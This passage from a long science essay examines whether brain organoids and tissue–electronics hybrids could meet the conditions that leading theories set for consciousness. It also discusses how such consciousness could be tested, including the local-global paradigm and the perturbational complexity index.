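In 2025 a team that included Massimini reported electrical recordings from ten children before and after this operation. While the children were awake, the disconnected cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep, and the connected hemisphere showed normal waking activity. The slow waves persisted long after surgery. They make it less likely that the disconnected cortex was conscious, but they don't settle the matter, because people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams.

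The result is discouraging for organoids. Human cortex apparently fell into a sleep-like state when surgeons isolated it, even though it had a blood supply, mature layers and a history in a body, all of which organoids lack.

The recordings are stronger evidence that cortex needs the rest of the brain than that it needs a body, because the operation also cuts the cortex off from the thalamus and from the brainstem systems that keep it awake. If the loss of those signals caused the slow waves, researchers might be able to replace the signals in a dish with chemicals, stimulation or an organoid of the relevant region.

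### Growing the missing parts or programming them

Engineers could supply most of the missing functions in software. Butlin and colleagues conclude that standard machine-learning methods could produce most of the indicators one at a time, though combining them would take experimentation. VanRullen and Kanai, for example, proposed in 2021 to connect specialised artificial networks through a shared space in which they could all represent information. A neural culture could be added to such a system as another module.

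Running the workspace on a computer would be the easiest way to add one to a hybrid, but it would leave the neurons with a minor role. According to workspace theory, the conscious information would be whatever entered the workspace.

The tissue could instead serve as the workspace, with software providing modules such as vision, long-term memory and speech. Butlin and colleagues think that, on this theory, how the modules are integrated matters more than exactly what each one is like. The narrow connection between tissue and chip would be less of a handicap in this arrangement, because a workspace is supposed to have limited capacity.

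The tissue would still have to select one signal from several, hold it and make it available to all the modules. If the encoder chose the signal beforehand, the selection would take place in software. Holding the signal would also be difficult, because activity in the Braille organoids lasted for up to 60 milliseconds after a single pulse, while human workspace activity begins only after about 250 milliseconds. The tissue would need to sustain a specific pattern for much longer without collapsing into a general burst.

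To test for ignition, researchers could strengthen one input in small steps. An ordinary response might grow gradually, but ignition should produce a sudden jump, followed by lasting activity that lets every module identify the input. Researchers would also have to freeze the software and shuffle the recordings to make sure the tissue was producing these effects.

Growing the whole workspace would be harder. It would take several organoids with different inputs, a central one that received signals from all of them, and working fibres running from it back to each. The Tokyo experiment with three connected organoids is a starting point, because signals from two sources converged on a third organoid and became easier to tell apart. Researchers would need to add competition between the signals and show that the third organoid's activity changed what the others did. The organoids would also need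 to retain what they learned, since Butlin and colleagues expect a system to need training before its modules can cooperate on complex tasks.

A monitor for higher-order theories could be a short program that compares an organoid's firing with its usual background activity and estimates how likely it is that a stimulus caused the firing. But on perceptual reality monitoring theory, that estimate would also have to guide a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, and present hybrids have no such system.

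A second organoid could do the monitoring instead, by learning to distinguish the first one's responses to stimulation from its spontaneous activity. Researchers would have to rule out that the second organoid was only detecting the stimulus. To test this, they could make the first organoid noisier while keeping the stimulus the same. A real monitor should then treat the first organoid's signals as less reliable, and the hybrid should depend on them less when it acts.

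Attention schema theory would require a similar second system that models attention instead of perception. Researchers would have to build the attention first, because a culture that receives only one signal has nothing for such a model to control.

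## Could one system meet all the conditions at once?

The brain of a healthy, awake person already meets all the conditions at once, according to each theory's own supporters. People can tell researchers what they experience, so theorists build their theories to count humans as conscious and would give up a theory that did not. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, which combines rival theories into one estimate of how likely a system is to be conscious, uses a human to check whether its method works.

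The theories' conditions are compatible even though the theories contradict one another. Suppose one theory says that a system is conscious if and only if it has property P, and another says the same of property Q. They disagree about any system with only one of the properties, but a system can have both. The human brain suggests that living tissue can have all the properties on the list. It is still unclear how far an artificial system can fall short of a brain and still have them all.

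If a system clearly met every theory's conditions, the estimated probability that it is conscious would depend much less on how much weight each theory gets than it does for current AI. In illustrative calculations, *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives current language models a probability of being conscious that ranges from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent, depending on the weights and how one reads the evidence. The range reflects these assumptions and is not a measurement.

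### What the human brain does not settle

The argument from the human brain covers only brain states that all the theories count as conscious. Suppose a face appears while someone is concentrating on something else, and it triggers feedback among their visual areas but no ignition. According to Mudrik and colleagues, Lamme would say the person experiences the face. A workspace theorist might call the same activity preconscious, and a higher-order theorist might call it unconscious because nothing in the brain represents the person as seeing a face.

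Besides containing the right parts, an engineered system would therefore have to enter a state like that of an awake person paying attention to what they see, in which feedback, broadcast and self-monitoring all operate on the same content.

*Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a review that identified more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, so nobody could check a system against every one. Even the leading theories disagree about which brain regions matter. The paper describes a database of 511 experiments that researchers interpreted in terms of four theories. Taken together, the brain-imaging results that support these theories implicate most of the cortex. Sorted by theory, they form four different maps, each consistent with the predictions of the theory it supports.

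Supporters of IIT emphasize the back of the cortex, while workspace and brainstem theorists emphasize other regions. Satisfying all three groups would require an equivalent of each region, or a good argument that only the region's function matters.

The theories also differ on exactly which part of a human brain is responsible for consciousness. This causes less trouble in a person than in a hybrid, because researchers test every theory against the same person's reports. When someone says they see an apple, supporters of IIT and of the workspace theory both have to explain an experience of an apple, whichever neurons they think are responsible. Hybrids have no reports that everyone accepts, so supporters of different theories need not agree about what a hybrid experiences.

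### How much of a brain is enough?

A person can be conscious with much less than a whole brain. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, the study of children who had one hemisphere surgically disconnected, cites a large literature suggesting that a single hemisphere can support consciousness. Supporters of IIT also point out that the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, does not seem to contribute directly to consciousness.

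The conditions also overlap. Cleeremans and colleagues note that recurrent processing is a key principle in workspace theory, IIT, predictive processing and some higher-order theories. Tissue with well-organised connections in both directions would therefore go some way towards meeting the conditions of several theories at once. *Brains and Where Else?* (2025) argues that the operations most theories describe are remarkably similar and not specific to brains, and it attributes the field's focus on brains mainly to convention and a lack of imagination. If that is right, a system may not need a brain's size or layout to meet the theories' conditions, but this is not evidence that a smaller or differently arranged system would be conscious.

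People with one working hemisphere are also a poor guide to tissue grown in a dish, because their remaining hemisphere developed in a body and kept its connections to the brainstem and senses. A disconnected hemisphere is a closer comparison, but the evidence about it is mixed. It produces the slow waves of deep sleep, yet *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* reports that it also keeps some of its normal large-scale organisation. The slow-wave study mentions two earlier brain-imaging studies that found such preserved networks. Researchers in one interpreted them as a sign of a lower level of consciousness, while those in the other considered a possible island of awareness. If researchers cannot decide whether half of a mature human cortex is conscious, having a large amount of healthy tissue is not enough to settle whether a system is conscious.

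*From cacophony to hierarchy* sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description they treat as critical, from outward behaviour, through computation and physical causal structure, to the living organism and its environment. Two systems that match at a later level must also match at the earlier ones. An exact copy of a living person in their surroundings would therefore satisfy every theory on the list. An organoid might not, because it copies the brain's cells but not their arrangement. Kosik told Live Science that organoid anatomy has only a "very loose resemblance" to the brain.

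### Three designs

A builder could divide the work between tissue and electronics in three main ways. The table compares the best version of each design, not anything that exists today. "Possible" means that nothing known rules it out.

| Theory and condition | A: isolated organoid or assembloid | B: tissue does all the relevant processing, and electronics serve as senses and actuators | C: tissue joined to software that supplies the workspace or self-monitoring |
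|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing: feedback between sensory stages | Possible, if part of the tissue acts as a sense organ | Possible | Possible, if the tissue does the perceiving |
| Biological naturalism: living cells | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the tissue only |
| Biological naturalism: a body to regulate | No | Possible | Possible, if the tissue does the regulating |
| IIT: a complex with substantial Φ | Possible | Possible, in the tissue | Possible, in the tissue only |
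| Global workspace: selection and broadcast | Possible, but with little to broadcast | Possible | Yes, in the whole system |
| Higher-order: monitoring of the system's own states | Possible, but with little to monitor | Possible | Yes, in the whole system |
| Could one thing meet every condition? | No | Possibly | Probably not |

Design A fails because it has no body to regulate, however well the tissue grows. Its entry for workspace theory is favorable even though an isolated assembloid receives no information from outside, because Dehaene holds that a workspace can ignite without a stimulus, as when someone closes their eyes and remembers something. In simulations, a workspace with no input still produces a constantly changing series of global patterns. Wood and colleagues think large-scale broadcasting already exists to some extent in organoids with several regions and is likely to develop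 further.

Lavazza suggests engineering assembloids with the structure that a theory such as global neuronal workspace theory requires. That could give design A the right connections. But a person's spontaneous thoughts draw on years of memories, and an assembloid that had never received input would have no such memories to broadcast and few perceptions to monitor.

In design B, the electronics do the work of eyes, ears and the nerves that control muscles. Medicine already offers a small example. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) describes a blind patient who reported simple visual experiences when researchers stimulated electrodes in the visual cortex. The electrodes only delivered a signal, which the patient's brain turned into an experience.

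The encoder in design B would have to do just as little processing. If software recognised a face and sent the tissue a pulse that meant "face", the software would have done most of the perceiving. The electronics could also connect the tissue to a robot body or to its own life support, so B could meet the bodily condition that A fails. But every "possible" in this column depends on the tissue being able to perceive, select, broadcast and monitor by itself.

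Design C looks easiest, because engineers know how to write much of the missing software. The "yes" entries assume that computational functionalism is true. The problem is that some conditions are met "in the tissue only" and others "in the whole system".

### When the theories credit different things

A hypothetical robot has a camera, a visual assembloid and a software workspace. When a red ball rolls past, the assembloid responds, and a decoder passes its response to the software. The software gives this signal priority over others and sends it to programs for memory, planning and speech. The robot then says that it sees a red ball.

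A workspace theorist could reasonably say that the robot as a whole is conscious of the ball. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe their earlier account of consciousness and whether machines can have it as a "purely computational answer". Commenting on a report by the AI company Anthropic, they also urge caution in comparing the human mind with a system that lacks a body and a lasting memory for events. The robot has a body of sorts, and engineers could give it such a memory.

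A supporter of IIT would locate the complex somewhere in the assembloid and exclude the computer. The assembloid's experience would depend on the causal structure of its own connections and might have nothing to do with a ball. The robot's announcement would not be a report of that experience, because it would come from software outside the complex.

A biological naturalist would also attribute consciousness only to the tissue, since the software is not alive. Someone who shared Seth's emphasis on the body might not consider even the tissue conscious unless the assembloid helped keep the robot functioning.

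Each of these theorists might find something conscious in the robot, but they would not all pick the same thing. To satisfy every theory at once, a single system must meet all of their conditions.

If an organoid sat in a cupboard beside an unconnected computer running a workspace program, the cupboard would contain living neurons, a complex and a workspace, but nobody would say that it contained one system that met all three conditions. Joining the two with a cable would make a more useful device, but under IIT, a narrow cable would still leave the computer outside the tissue's complex.

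Something in the robot could still be conscious whichever theory was true, but this would require the tissue to fully meet the conditions of some theories and the whole robot to fully meet those of the others. Even then, the same would be true of the cupboard, so the hybrid would be no better a candidate than its separate parts.

We would also not know which thing was conscious, or what it was conscious of. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, David Chalmers raises a similar question about chatbots, where a user might be talking to a model, the hardware that runs it, or something that exists only for one conversation. In a hybrid, the candidates are also made of different materials.

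Seth told Scientific American that if an organoid is conscious according to one person's favourite theory but not another's, any confidence that it is conscious vanishes. Design C does not solve this problem, because every theorist could say yes, but about different things.

### Can biology and functionalism agree?

Klatzmann and Doerig describe one way a biological naturalist and a functionalist could both be right. They distinguish two kinds of biological naturalism. Type A is the view that living tissue matters even if a machine could process information in exactly the same way. Type B is the view that living tissue matters because it processes information in ways no machine can.

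They argue that no experiment could support Type A. In their example, which resembles the thought experiment about replacing neurons with silicon, a patient with a perfect substitute for part of the brain would behave as before, so no test could show that the patient's consciousness had faded. Type B is compatible with computational functionalism, because the processing needed for consciousness might be possible only in living systems.

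Type B alone is not enough to make design C work. If only living tissue can run a proper workspace, the software version is merely an imitation, and both sides should reject it. If software can run one, the tissue must contribute something else that matters for consciousness and that machines cannot do. Nobody has identified such a contribution. Klatzmann and Doerig note that some proposals, such as dendritic integration, have experimental links to consciousness but no proof that machines could not do the same, while for others the reverse is true.

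A more radical response is to drop IIT and Type A naturalism, the theories that cause the difficulty. Doerig also helped to devise the unfolding argument, a similar objection to IIT. Without the two theories, design C would have far fewer conditions to meet. But dropping them would abandon the attempt to satisfy every leading theory, and anyone who thinks IIT may be true would have no reason to accept this response.

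### Could better electronics fix design C?

Engineers could replace the software workspace with a neuromorphic chip, in which the feedback runs through physical circuits. This would answer IIT's objection to ordinary computers, and the chip might have a large complex. If it did, the hybrid would have two complexes, one in the tissue and one in the chip, and IIT would imply two subjects. To produce a single subject, the engineers would have to connect the tissue and chip so tightly that the whole had more integrated information than either part.

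Present interfaces fall far short of that. Even if each of the roughly 1,000 electrodes under a DishBrain culture could exchange signals with its own neuron, only about one cell in 1,000 would communicate directly with the chip. By contrast, Talavera and Ulmann put the human brain at about 10¹¹ cells and 10¹⁴ synapses, an average of 1,000 synapses per cell. These counts do not determine where a complex ends, but they suggest that the boundary between tissue and chip would remain the weakest point for a long time.

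If engineers overcame this, the resulting complex would be only partly alive, which some biological naturalists might accept. People have non-living parts, such as tooth enamel, and a pacemaker does not make its owner less of an organism. If tissue and chip maintained each other, the whole hybrid could have something at stake. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* discusses a theory by Krakauer and colleagues that defines individuals by the information they maintain about themselves over time. On this approach, a system must be a self-maintaining individual but need not be made of tissue. A naturalist who thinks neurons' chemistry or metabolism is essential would still object to a workspace made of silicon.

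Living tissue can form a much denser connection than an electrode array. Owen and colleagues consider human organoids implanted in a mouse's brain to give them a blood supply. They ask whether such an organoid could join the complex responsible for the mouse's consciousness, so that the organoid's neurons would contribute to the mouse's experience. This is unknown, but a merger is more plausible than with a chip because axons can grow across the boundary in both directions. The same method could turn design C into design B by connecting tissue that perceives to tissue that acts as a workspace.

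### What design B would take

Design B avoids the main problem with Design C because the living cells, the complex, the workspace and the monitor could all be in one piece of tissue. Theorists might still disagree, because the tissue could split into several complexes, and the largest might not include the workspace. But they would be disagreeing about parts of one living network, much as they do about a person.

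Design B would need tissue far more organised than any researchers have grown. No organoid outside an animal has yet shown even the feedback between sensory stages that the strict version of recurrent processing theory requires. The tissue would need that feedback as well as long-lasting memory, competition between signals, and some form of self-monitoring.

Blood vessels and additional regions would help, but neither would ensure that the regions connected correctly. Talavera and Ulmann also note that organoids vary in their cells and structure even when grown under controlled conditions, so two assembloids built to the same plan might work differently. Design B relies on this living tissue for its hardest functions, even though engineers control it less than the rest of the hybrid.

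If Croxford and Bayne are right that a brain needs a history of interaction, assembling the parts and switching the system on would not be enough to make it work.

### Would it still be artificial?

At full scale, design B would have blood vessels, a layered cortex, a thalamus and a brainstem, and it would have spent years controlling a body. It would be very close to a human brain with electronic sense organs. According to Discover's *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma*, Greely asked in 2020 at what point something that looks and acts like a human brain must be treated as one, "or a human being".

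Whether such a system counts as artificial depends on what the word means. Its origin would be artificial, because people would have made it on purpose in a laboratory. But the source of its organisation matters more, since a child conceived by IVF also begins in a laboratory and nobody thinks the child's brain is artificial. In a full-scale version of design B, evolved genes and the tissue's own activity would shape most of the wiring, and its makers might understand it no better than they understand their own brains. A neuromorphic chip is artificial in a stronger sense, because engineers choose how its circuits connect.

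According to Discover, organoids have to resemble brains to be useful, but the more closely they do, the harder it is to justify using them. Design B involves a similar trade-off. The more closely it copies a human brain, the safer it is to say that it meets every theory's conditions, but the less it tells us about consciousness in anything other than a brain. A complete copy would mostly show that people can grow a brain by other means.

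A smaller system with a new layout would be more interesting. A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, and researchers in the organoid intelligence programme hope to grow organoids of about 10 million cells. Engineers might one day join ten of these in an arrangement found in no animal, with one organoid as the workspace, others for vision, touch and memory, and a brainstem organoid to control the oxygen supply. It would be artificial in its design as well as its origin, but still made of living neurons with physical feedback between them. Whether it met all the conditions would depend partly on details the theories leave open, such as how many specialised systems a workspace needs and how many bodily needs a system must regulate before it has something at stake.

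## How could consciousness in a dish be tested?

Researchers usually find out what people experience by asking them. In a typical experiment, they show a picture so faint that people only sometimes see it, then compare brain activity when people say they saw it with activity when they say they didn't. According to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, most research on the brain activity behind particular experiences has relied on such comparisons. Researchers can't make them with a culture because it can't report whether it saw anything.

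Doctors have a similar problem with patients who cannot speak. They look for signs such as blinking or recoiling from a painful stimulus, but Scientific American points out that an organoid can do neither. Some patients who cannot move have responded in a brain scanner. In 2006 Adrian Owen's team asked an unresponsive woman to imagine playing tennis, and areas of her brain involved in movement became active, as they do in healthy volunteers. This test depends on the patient understanding the instruction.

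A hybrid's behaviour is not enough to show that it is conscious, because experimenters decide what counts as its actions. An injured animal guarding its leg behaves as we do, probably from a similar cause, but a paddle moved by a decoder doesn't resemble anything we do in pain. A reaction in the tissue is not enough either. The Stanford pain-pathway assembloid reacts to an irritant, but the legal scholar Alta Charo says in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) that it lacks the circuitry to feel pain.

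Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted procedure for deciding whether organoids are conscious. Two proposed tests don't require behaviour. They involve stimulating the tissue and looking for a response that goes with consciousness in people. One checks whether the tissue responds differently when a pattern of stimuli is broken, and the other measures how complex the response is.

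### A surprising fifth "ba"

Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist at Ruhr University Bochum, and Stanislas Dehaene published the first proposal in the journal *Neuron* on 11 November 2026. *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* (Weiler, 2026) quotes Melloni as saying she does not believe present organoids are conscious. She thinks future ones might be, and wants scientists to start working out how to test them now.

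The proposal contains eight tests of varying difficulty, according to *Neuron*, a Russian news report from 5-tv.ru. In each test, researchers would repeat a sequence of electrical pulses, then change the sequence and record whether the tissue's activity showed that it had detected the change.

The report explains the idea with spoken syllables. Suppose someone hears "ba ba ba ba bu" again and again. The "bu" stands out at first because it differs from the sounds just before it, but after several repetitions the listener expects it. If the sequence then ends with a fifth "ba" instead, that "ba" is surprising even though it matches the four sounds before it.

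Neuroscientists call this the local-global design because a sound can break the pattern at two levels:

| Usual sequence | Sequence now | Local surprise: does the last sound differ from those just before it? | Global surprise: does the whole sequence differ from the usual one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ba ba ba ba bu | ba ba ba ba bu | Yes | No |
| ba ba ba ba bu | ba ba ba ba ba | No | Yes |
| ba ba ba ba ba | ba ba ba ba ba | No | No |
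| ba ba ba ba ba | ba ba ba ba bu | Yes | Yes |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows, because the listener hears the same five sounds in both. If the brain responds differently to the last sound, the cause must be what the listener heard before those five.

In people, the local response appears within about 200 milliseconds and comes mainly from the auditory cortex. It can occur during sleep, in some comas and without attention. The global response starts at around 300 milliseconds and involves a much wider network. When Tristan Bekinschtein, Dehaene and colleagues introduced the design in 2009, they found the global response only in people who had noticed the pattern. Workspace theorists interpret the global response as a sign of ignition.

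### From syllables to pulses

*A theory of memory for binary sequences* explains why broken sequences suit subjects that cannot talk. The method needs no language or deliberate response, so researchers could use it with infants and animals. For the same reason, they could use it with tissue, if the tissue can learn the sequence.

A local response would be weak evidence of anything more than ordinary cell behaviour. If four pulses arrive at one electrode, the synapses they activate may weaken. A fifth pulse at a different electrode would then produce a larger response because it activates synapses that haven't weakened, even if the culture has predicted nothing. *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) describes a similar weakening, "repeated-stimulation depression". Hirokazu Takahashi's group at the University of Tokyo has reported stronger responses to rare pulses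 than to common ones in flat cultures of rat neurons, so simple cultures may already pass the easiest tests.

Fatigue would weaken the culture's response to a fifth identical pulse, so it cannot explain a stronger response when that pulse is unexpected.

Omitting the last pulse is a stricter test. 5-tv.ru reports that Melloni and Dehaene are particularly interested in whether an organoid reacts when an expected pulse does not arrive. Current could not directly cause such a reaction, because none would be flowing. The reaction could still be an echo of the earlier pulses, since a network that has received pulses at a steady rhythm may keep firing in that rhythm for a while, much as the loop of four organoids kept repeating the order in which researchers had activated them. To rule this out, researchers could compare the same silence in two conditions, one where a fifth pulse usually follows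 and one where the sequence normally stops at four.

Researchers could make such a test harder by using a longer sequence, which requires more memory. An irregular sequence is also harder than a regular one of the same length, and *A theory of memory for binary sequences* argues that people remember sequences by compressing them. Researchers could also keep the rule and change the electrodes. If a culture learned "four the same, then one different" with one pair of electrodes, and then reacted when a sequence at a new pair broke the rule, it would show more than memory for particular pulses.

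The main difficulty for current tissue is retaining a pattern through the gap between sequences. Activity in the Braille organoids died away too quickly to do this, so similar tissue would have to store the pattern in its synapses. The cart-pole organoids soon lost what they had learned, but a session of this kind could be short enough that this wouldn't matter.

### What would passing mean?

Experiments on monkeys support the connection between the global response and consciousness. *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* used the design with anaesthetised macaques. When researchers strongly stimulated the central thalamus, the monkeys' brains responded to local surprises again, and their response to global surprises partly returned. The anaesthetic was still present, so the response followed the state of the brain and not simply the presence of the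 drug. The result also suggests that a cortical organoid might need thalamic tissue, or a substitute for its signals, to pass the test.

However, conscious people often fail to produce the response when they are busy with another task, even though they can hear the sounds. An organoid could therefore fail the test while having some simple experience. The test can also wrongly suggest that an unconscious brain is conscious. In 2015 Athina Tzovara and colleagues reported that the brains of some comatose patients distinguished global patterns, although other researchers, including Lionel Naccache, disputed what this showed.

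A short computer program could pass too. It would only have to store the usual sequence, compare each new one with it and signal any difference. Nobody would conclude that the program was conscious. The global response is informative in people because the human brain seems to need widespread, conscious processing to produce it, but a culture might produce it in some simpler way. According to 5-tv.ru, if an organoid reacted as people do in several of the tests, researchers would have grounds to study its cognitive abilities further.

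### Measuring an echo

The perturbational complexity index does not require the tissue to learn anything. Marcello Massimini's group developed it for patients whose behaviour gives no clear sign of whether they are conscious. The method works as follows:

1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse into the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response. The researchers repeat this many times and average the recordings, which removes activity unrelated to the pulse.
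2. They estimate where in the cortex the response occurred and draw up a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if activity there was clearly above its usual level, and 0 if not.
3. They compress the table, much as a computer shrinks a file. The harder it is to compress, the more complex the response.

A row such as 0101010101010101 compresses well, because "01, eight times" describes it completely. The row 0001101001000101 has no such shortcut. The index is

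PCI = c × log₂ L ÷ (L × H)

where L is the number of entries, c is the number of distinct patterns the compression method finds, and H is the entropy of the entries, calculated with the same formula as the entropy of DishBrain's firing. Dividing by H corrects for the proportion of 1s, so that a table does not score higher merely because more of the brain responded. A large random table scores close to 1 and a highly repetitive one close to 0.

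In deep sleep, a pulse usually produces a strong but simple wave, which either stays near the coil or spreads in much the same form. When someone is awake, the response is both integrated and differentiated, because it reaches many areas and they respond at different times and in different ways. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* describes neural complexity as this combination. The index is also high in REM sleep and under ketamine, when people are unresponsive but often dreaming, so it does not simply measure whether someone can react.

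In 2016, Silvia Casarotto, Massimini and colleagues set a threshold of 0.31 using 150 people who could say, either at the time or after waking, whether they had been conscious. The threshold separated the conscious and unconscious cases without error. The team then tested patients with brain injuries. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above the threshold. So did 9 of 43 patients who had shown no such signs. Those nine may have been conscious but unable to show it, and nobody could confirm this by asking them.

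### A threshold for a few millimetres of tissue

In 2018 Andrea Lavazza and Massimini proposed adapting the index to brain organoids. Electrodes could deliver the pulse and record the response, and the calculation would be the same. The approach is attractive because the culture would not need senses, behaviour or understanding.

In 2018, a team that included Massimini showed that an adapted version of the index works on slices of animal cortex in a dish. An isolated slice tends to switch between bursts of activity and silence, somewhat like the cortex in deep sleep. When the team used drugs to reduce this switching, the slices' responses became more complex.

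That result helps explain why the index falls in sleep, but it also shows that an organoid's score would be hard to interpret. Few people think a slice became conscious when the drugs took effect. So complexity can rise in tissue for the same kind of reason that it rises in a person waking up, without being much evidence that an experience has begun.

The number 0.31 does not transfer to an organoid because it comes from scalp recordings of a whole cortex, divided into a particular number of places and moments. An electrode array records a few square millimetres of tissue, often as spike counts instead of a smooth voltage. Changing the number of electrodes or the length of the recording would change the score, even if the tissue's activity stayed the same.

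The strength of the pulse also affects the score. *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* used a current of 4 microamperes because weaker pulses usually had no effect, while stronger ones risked driving the organoid close to its maximum response. At either extreme the table would be nearly uniform, since almost nothing or almost everything would respond. An organoid could therefore receive a low score because the researchers chose the wrong current. Trying a range of currents would help, but reporting only the highest score would exaggerate the tissue's complexity.

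A more basic problem is that setting a threshold requires both cases known to be conscious and cases known to be unconscious. Casarotto and colleagues could wake people and ask whether they had been dreaming. No organoid is known to be conscious, so researchers lack the conscious cases they would need to set a threshold for organoids.

Brain recordings from a similarly small area could narrow the gap. In lecture slides, Dehaene (2026) presents a visual version of the local-global design in which researchers recorded from a patch of monkeys' prefrontal cortex only four millimetres square, about the size of a large organoid. Researchers could stimulate such a patch in awake and anaesthetised monkeys and calculate the index from it alone. The resulting threshold would suit an organoid's scale much better, but it would indicate whether the patch belonged to a conscious brain, not whether the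 patch would be conscious by itself.

The index is more useful for comparisons within the same kind of tissue. Researchers could follow one organoid as it matured, or compare single organoids with assembloids, using the same electrodes and currents throughout. A large rise would be a good reason to look more closely, though it would not show that the tissue was conscious. Lavazza also suggests setting aside patterns of activity that have turned out to be unrelated to consciousness in normally developing brains.

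### From people to organoids in stages

In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), Bayne, Seth, Massimini and colleagues treat both methods as "C-tests", procedures for finding out whether something is conscious. They argue that most existing C-tests are of limited use and that new ones are urgently needed, partly because of developments such as organoids.

Researchers can compare tests by the population each is meant for, how often it misses consciousness, how often it detects consciousness that isn't there, and how confident we can be in its results. A test can do well in one population and badly in another. The tennis test rarely gives a false positive in brain-injured patients, because someone who follows the instruction to imagine playing tennis has almost certainly understood it. But it misses many conscious patients, and would miss any conscious infant or organoid.

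One strategy treats consciousness as a natural kind, meaning that it has an underlying nature that explains its signs, as the structure of gold explains its colour and weight. Researchers begin with healthy adults, where they can check tests against what people say. They look for several tests that agree, extend them to patients or animals that differ only slightly from those adults, and revise the tests when the results conflict. Scientists learned to measure temperature more accurately in a similar way. Early thermometers had to agree roughly with what felt hot or cold, but later instruments corrected people's impressions and worked at temperatures nobody could feel.

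Tests of consciousness are hard to extend from brain-injured patients to organoids. A patient's brain developed in a body, and an organoid differs from it in size, structure, history and input all at once. If the tests disagreed, researchers would not know which difference was responsible.

Intermediate cases could break this step into smaller ones. The disconnected hemispheres of children who have had epilepsy surgery are mature human cortex without normal input. Human organoids transplanted into rats are unusual tissue that receives normal input, and researchers can compare their activity when the rat is awake and under anaesthesia. If a test gave sensible and consistent results in both the hemispheres and the transplants, researchers would have more reason to trust it in an assembloid. They would also need to try the test on tissue that should fail it. The human cerebellum seems to contribute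 little to consciousness, so if cerebellar organoids passed as easily as cortical ones, most theorists would conclude that the test was detecting something common to neural tissue in general.

Agreement between tests helps only if they don't share the same fault. A complexity measure and a local-global test might both respond to how well connected a network is. If so, passing both would count as only one piece of evidence of consciousness in an organoid.

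### Experience or information processing?

Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux argued in *Neuron* in May 2026 that this kind of fault affects much of the science of consciousness. AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?* summarises their case. Hiding a picture with a mask or making it very faint removes the experience of seeing it, but usually also stops the brain from processing it properly. Any difference in brain activity between "seen" and "unseen" could then reflect either change. The four researchers warn that many markers used to support claims about consciousness in animals, AI and organoids may mainly track information processing.

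The review *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* describes the synchrony, rhythms and entropy of an organoid's activity as "quantifiable metrics for proto-conscious states". But these metrics measure how a network behaves, which may have little to do with experience. For example, DishBrain's entropy changed, but nobody took this as evidence that the culture enjoyed playing Pong.

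The criticism also applies to Melloni and Dehaene's tests. People who notice the "ba ba ba ba bu" pattern differ from those who don't in what they remember and expect, as well as in what they experience. The complexity index has the same weakness, since almost everything the brain does changes between deep sleep and waking. Both tests can still be useful for patients, because experience and rich information processing usually occur together in people, so a sign of one is a fair sign of the other. For organoids, we are still trying to find out whether the two occur together.

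Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues recommend studying conditions in which the brain processes information without awareness, such as blindsight and hemispatial neglect. People with neglect are unaware of things on one side, even though their brains still process some of them. If people performed equally well with normal sight and with blindsight, a marker present only in normal sight would be better evidence of experience than one present in both.

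Something similar might be possible without language. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig studied monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex. The monkeys could touch the location of a light in the affected part of their visual field, but when they could also signal "no light", they chose that instead. Researchers could in principle give a hybrid two outputs, one to act on a stimulus and another to indicate whether anything was there, then look for cases where the two disagreed. Present cultures could not do this, and a disagreement might only mean that the second output was less sensitive. But such an experiment would at least address the objection, which a more complicated game would not.

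Better theories would help too, because they could explain why a marker should apply to unfamiliar tissue. The largest direct comparison of two leading theories did not produce a better theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions that supporters of both theories had agreed on in advance. Melloni was a senior member of the team, and Dehaene, Koch and Tononi took part. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes.

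Supporters of IIT had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but the team did not find this. Workspace theorists had predicted a second ignition when the picture disappeared, because the content of the workspace should then change. The team mostly failed to find that either, and the prefrontal cortex held only limited information about some features of the pictures. Other predictions of both theories did better, so the experiment refuted neither.

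These results do not directly undermine the tests. The complexity index works in patients whether or not IIT is true, just as doctors could use fever to detect infection before they knew about bacteria. But success in patients justifies using a test only on similar cases. To use it on an organoid, researchers need a theory that gives them reason to think the link between marker and experience will hold in very different tissue. Important predictions of both candidate theories have failed in ordinary human brains.

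### When software produces the marker

Hybrids create a further problem because their software might produce the signal researchers are looking for. An encoder that had learned the usual sequence could send a stronger pulse whenever the pattern broke. The tissue would then respond more strongly to the unexpected event, even though the software, not the tissue, had detected it. A decoder could also learn to recognise broken sequences from faint differences in the spikes and produce a surprise signal even if those differences had no effect on the rest of the culture.

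Software can even produce some of the more elaborate signs of a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache discuss a report in which Anthropic researchers describe a "J-space" in the middle layers of a large language model. It contains information the model can report and resembles the human workspace in several ways. If engineers attached such a model to an organoid, the hybrid would show these features whatever the organoid did. The hybrid might also output a claim to be conscious, but a language model learns to generate text about experience from human writing, so the claim would not be evidence about the tissue.

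Researchers can avoid much of this by testing the neurons with the learning software switched off. A simple program would deliver pulses of fixed strength in a fixed order, and the researchers would analyse the raw recordings instead of the decoder's output. For the complexity index, they would also have to stop the chip from stimulating the neurons during the response, since that stimulation would add its own patterns.

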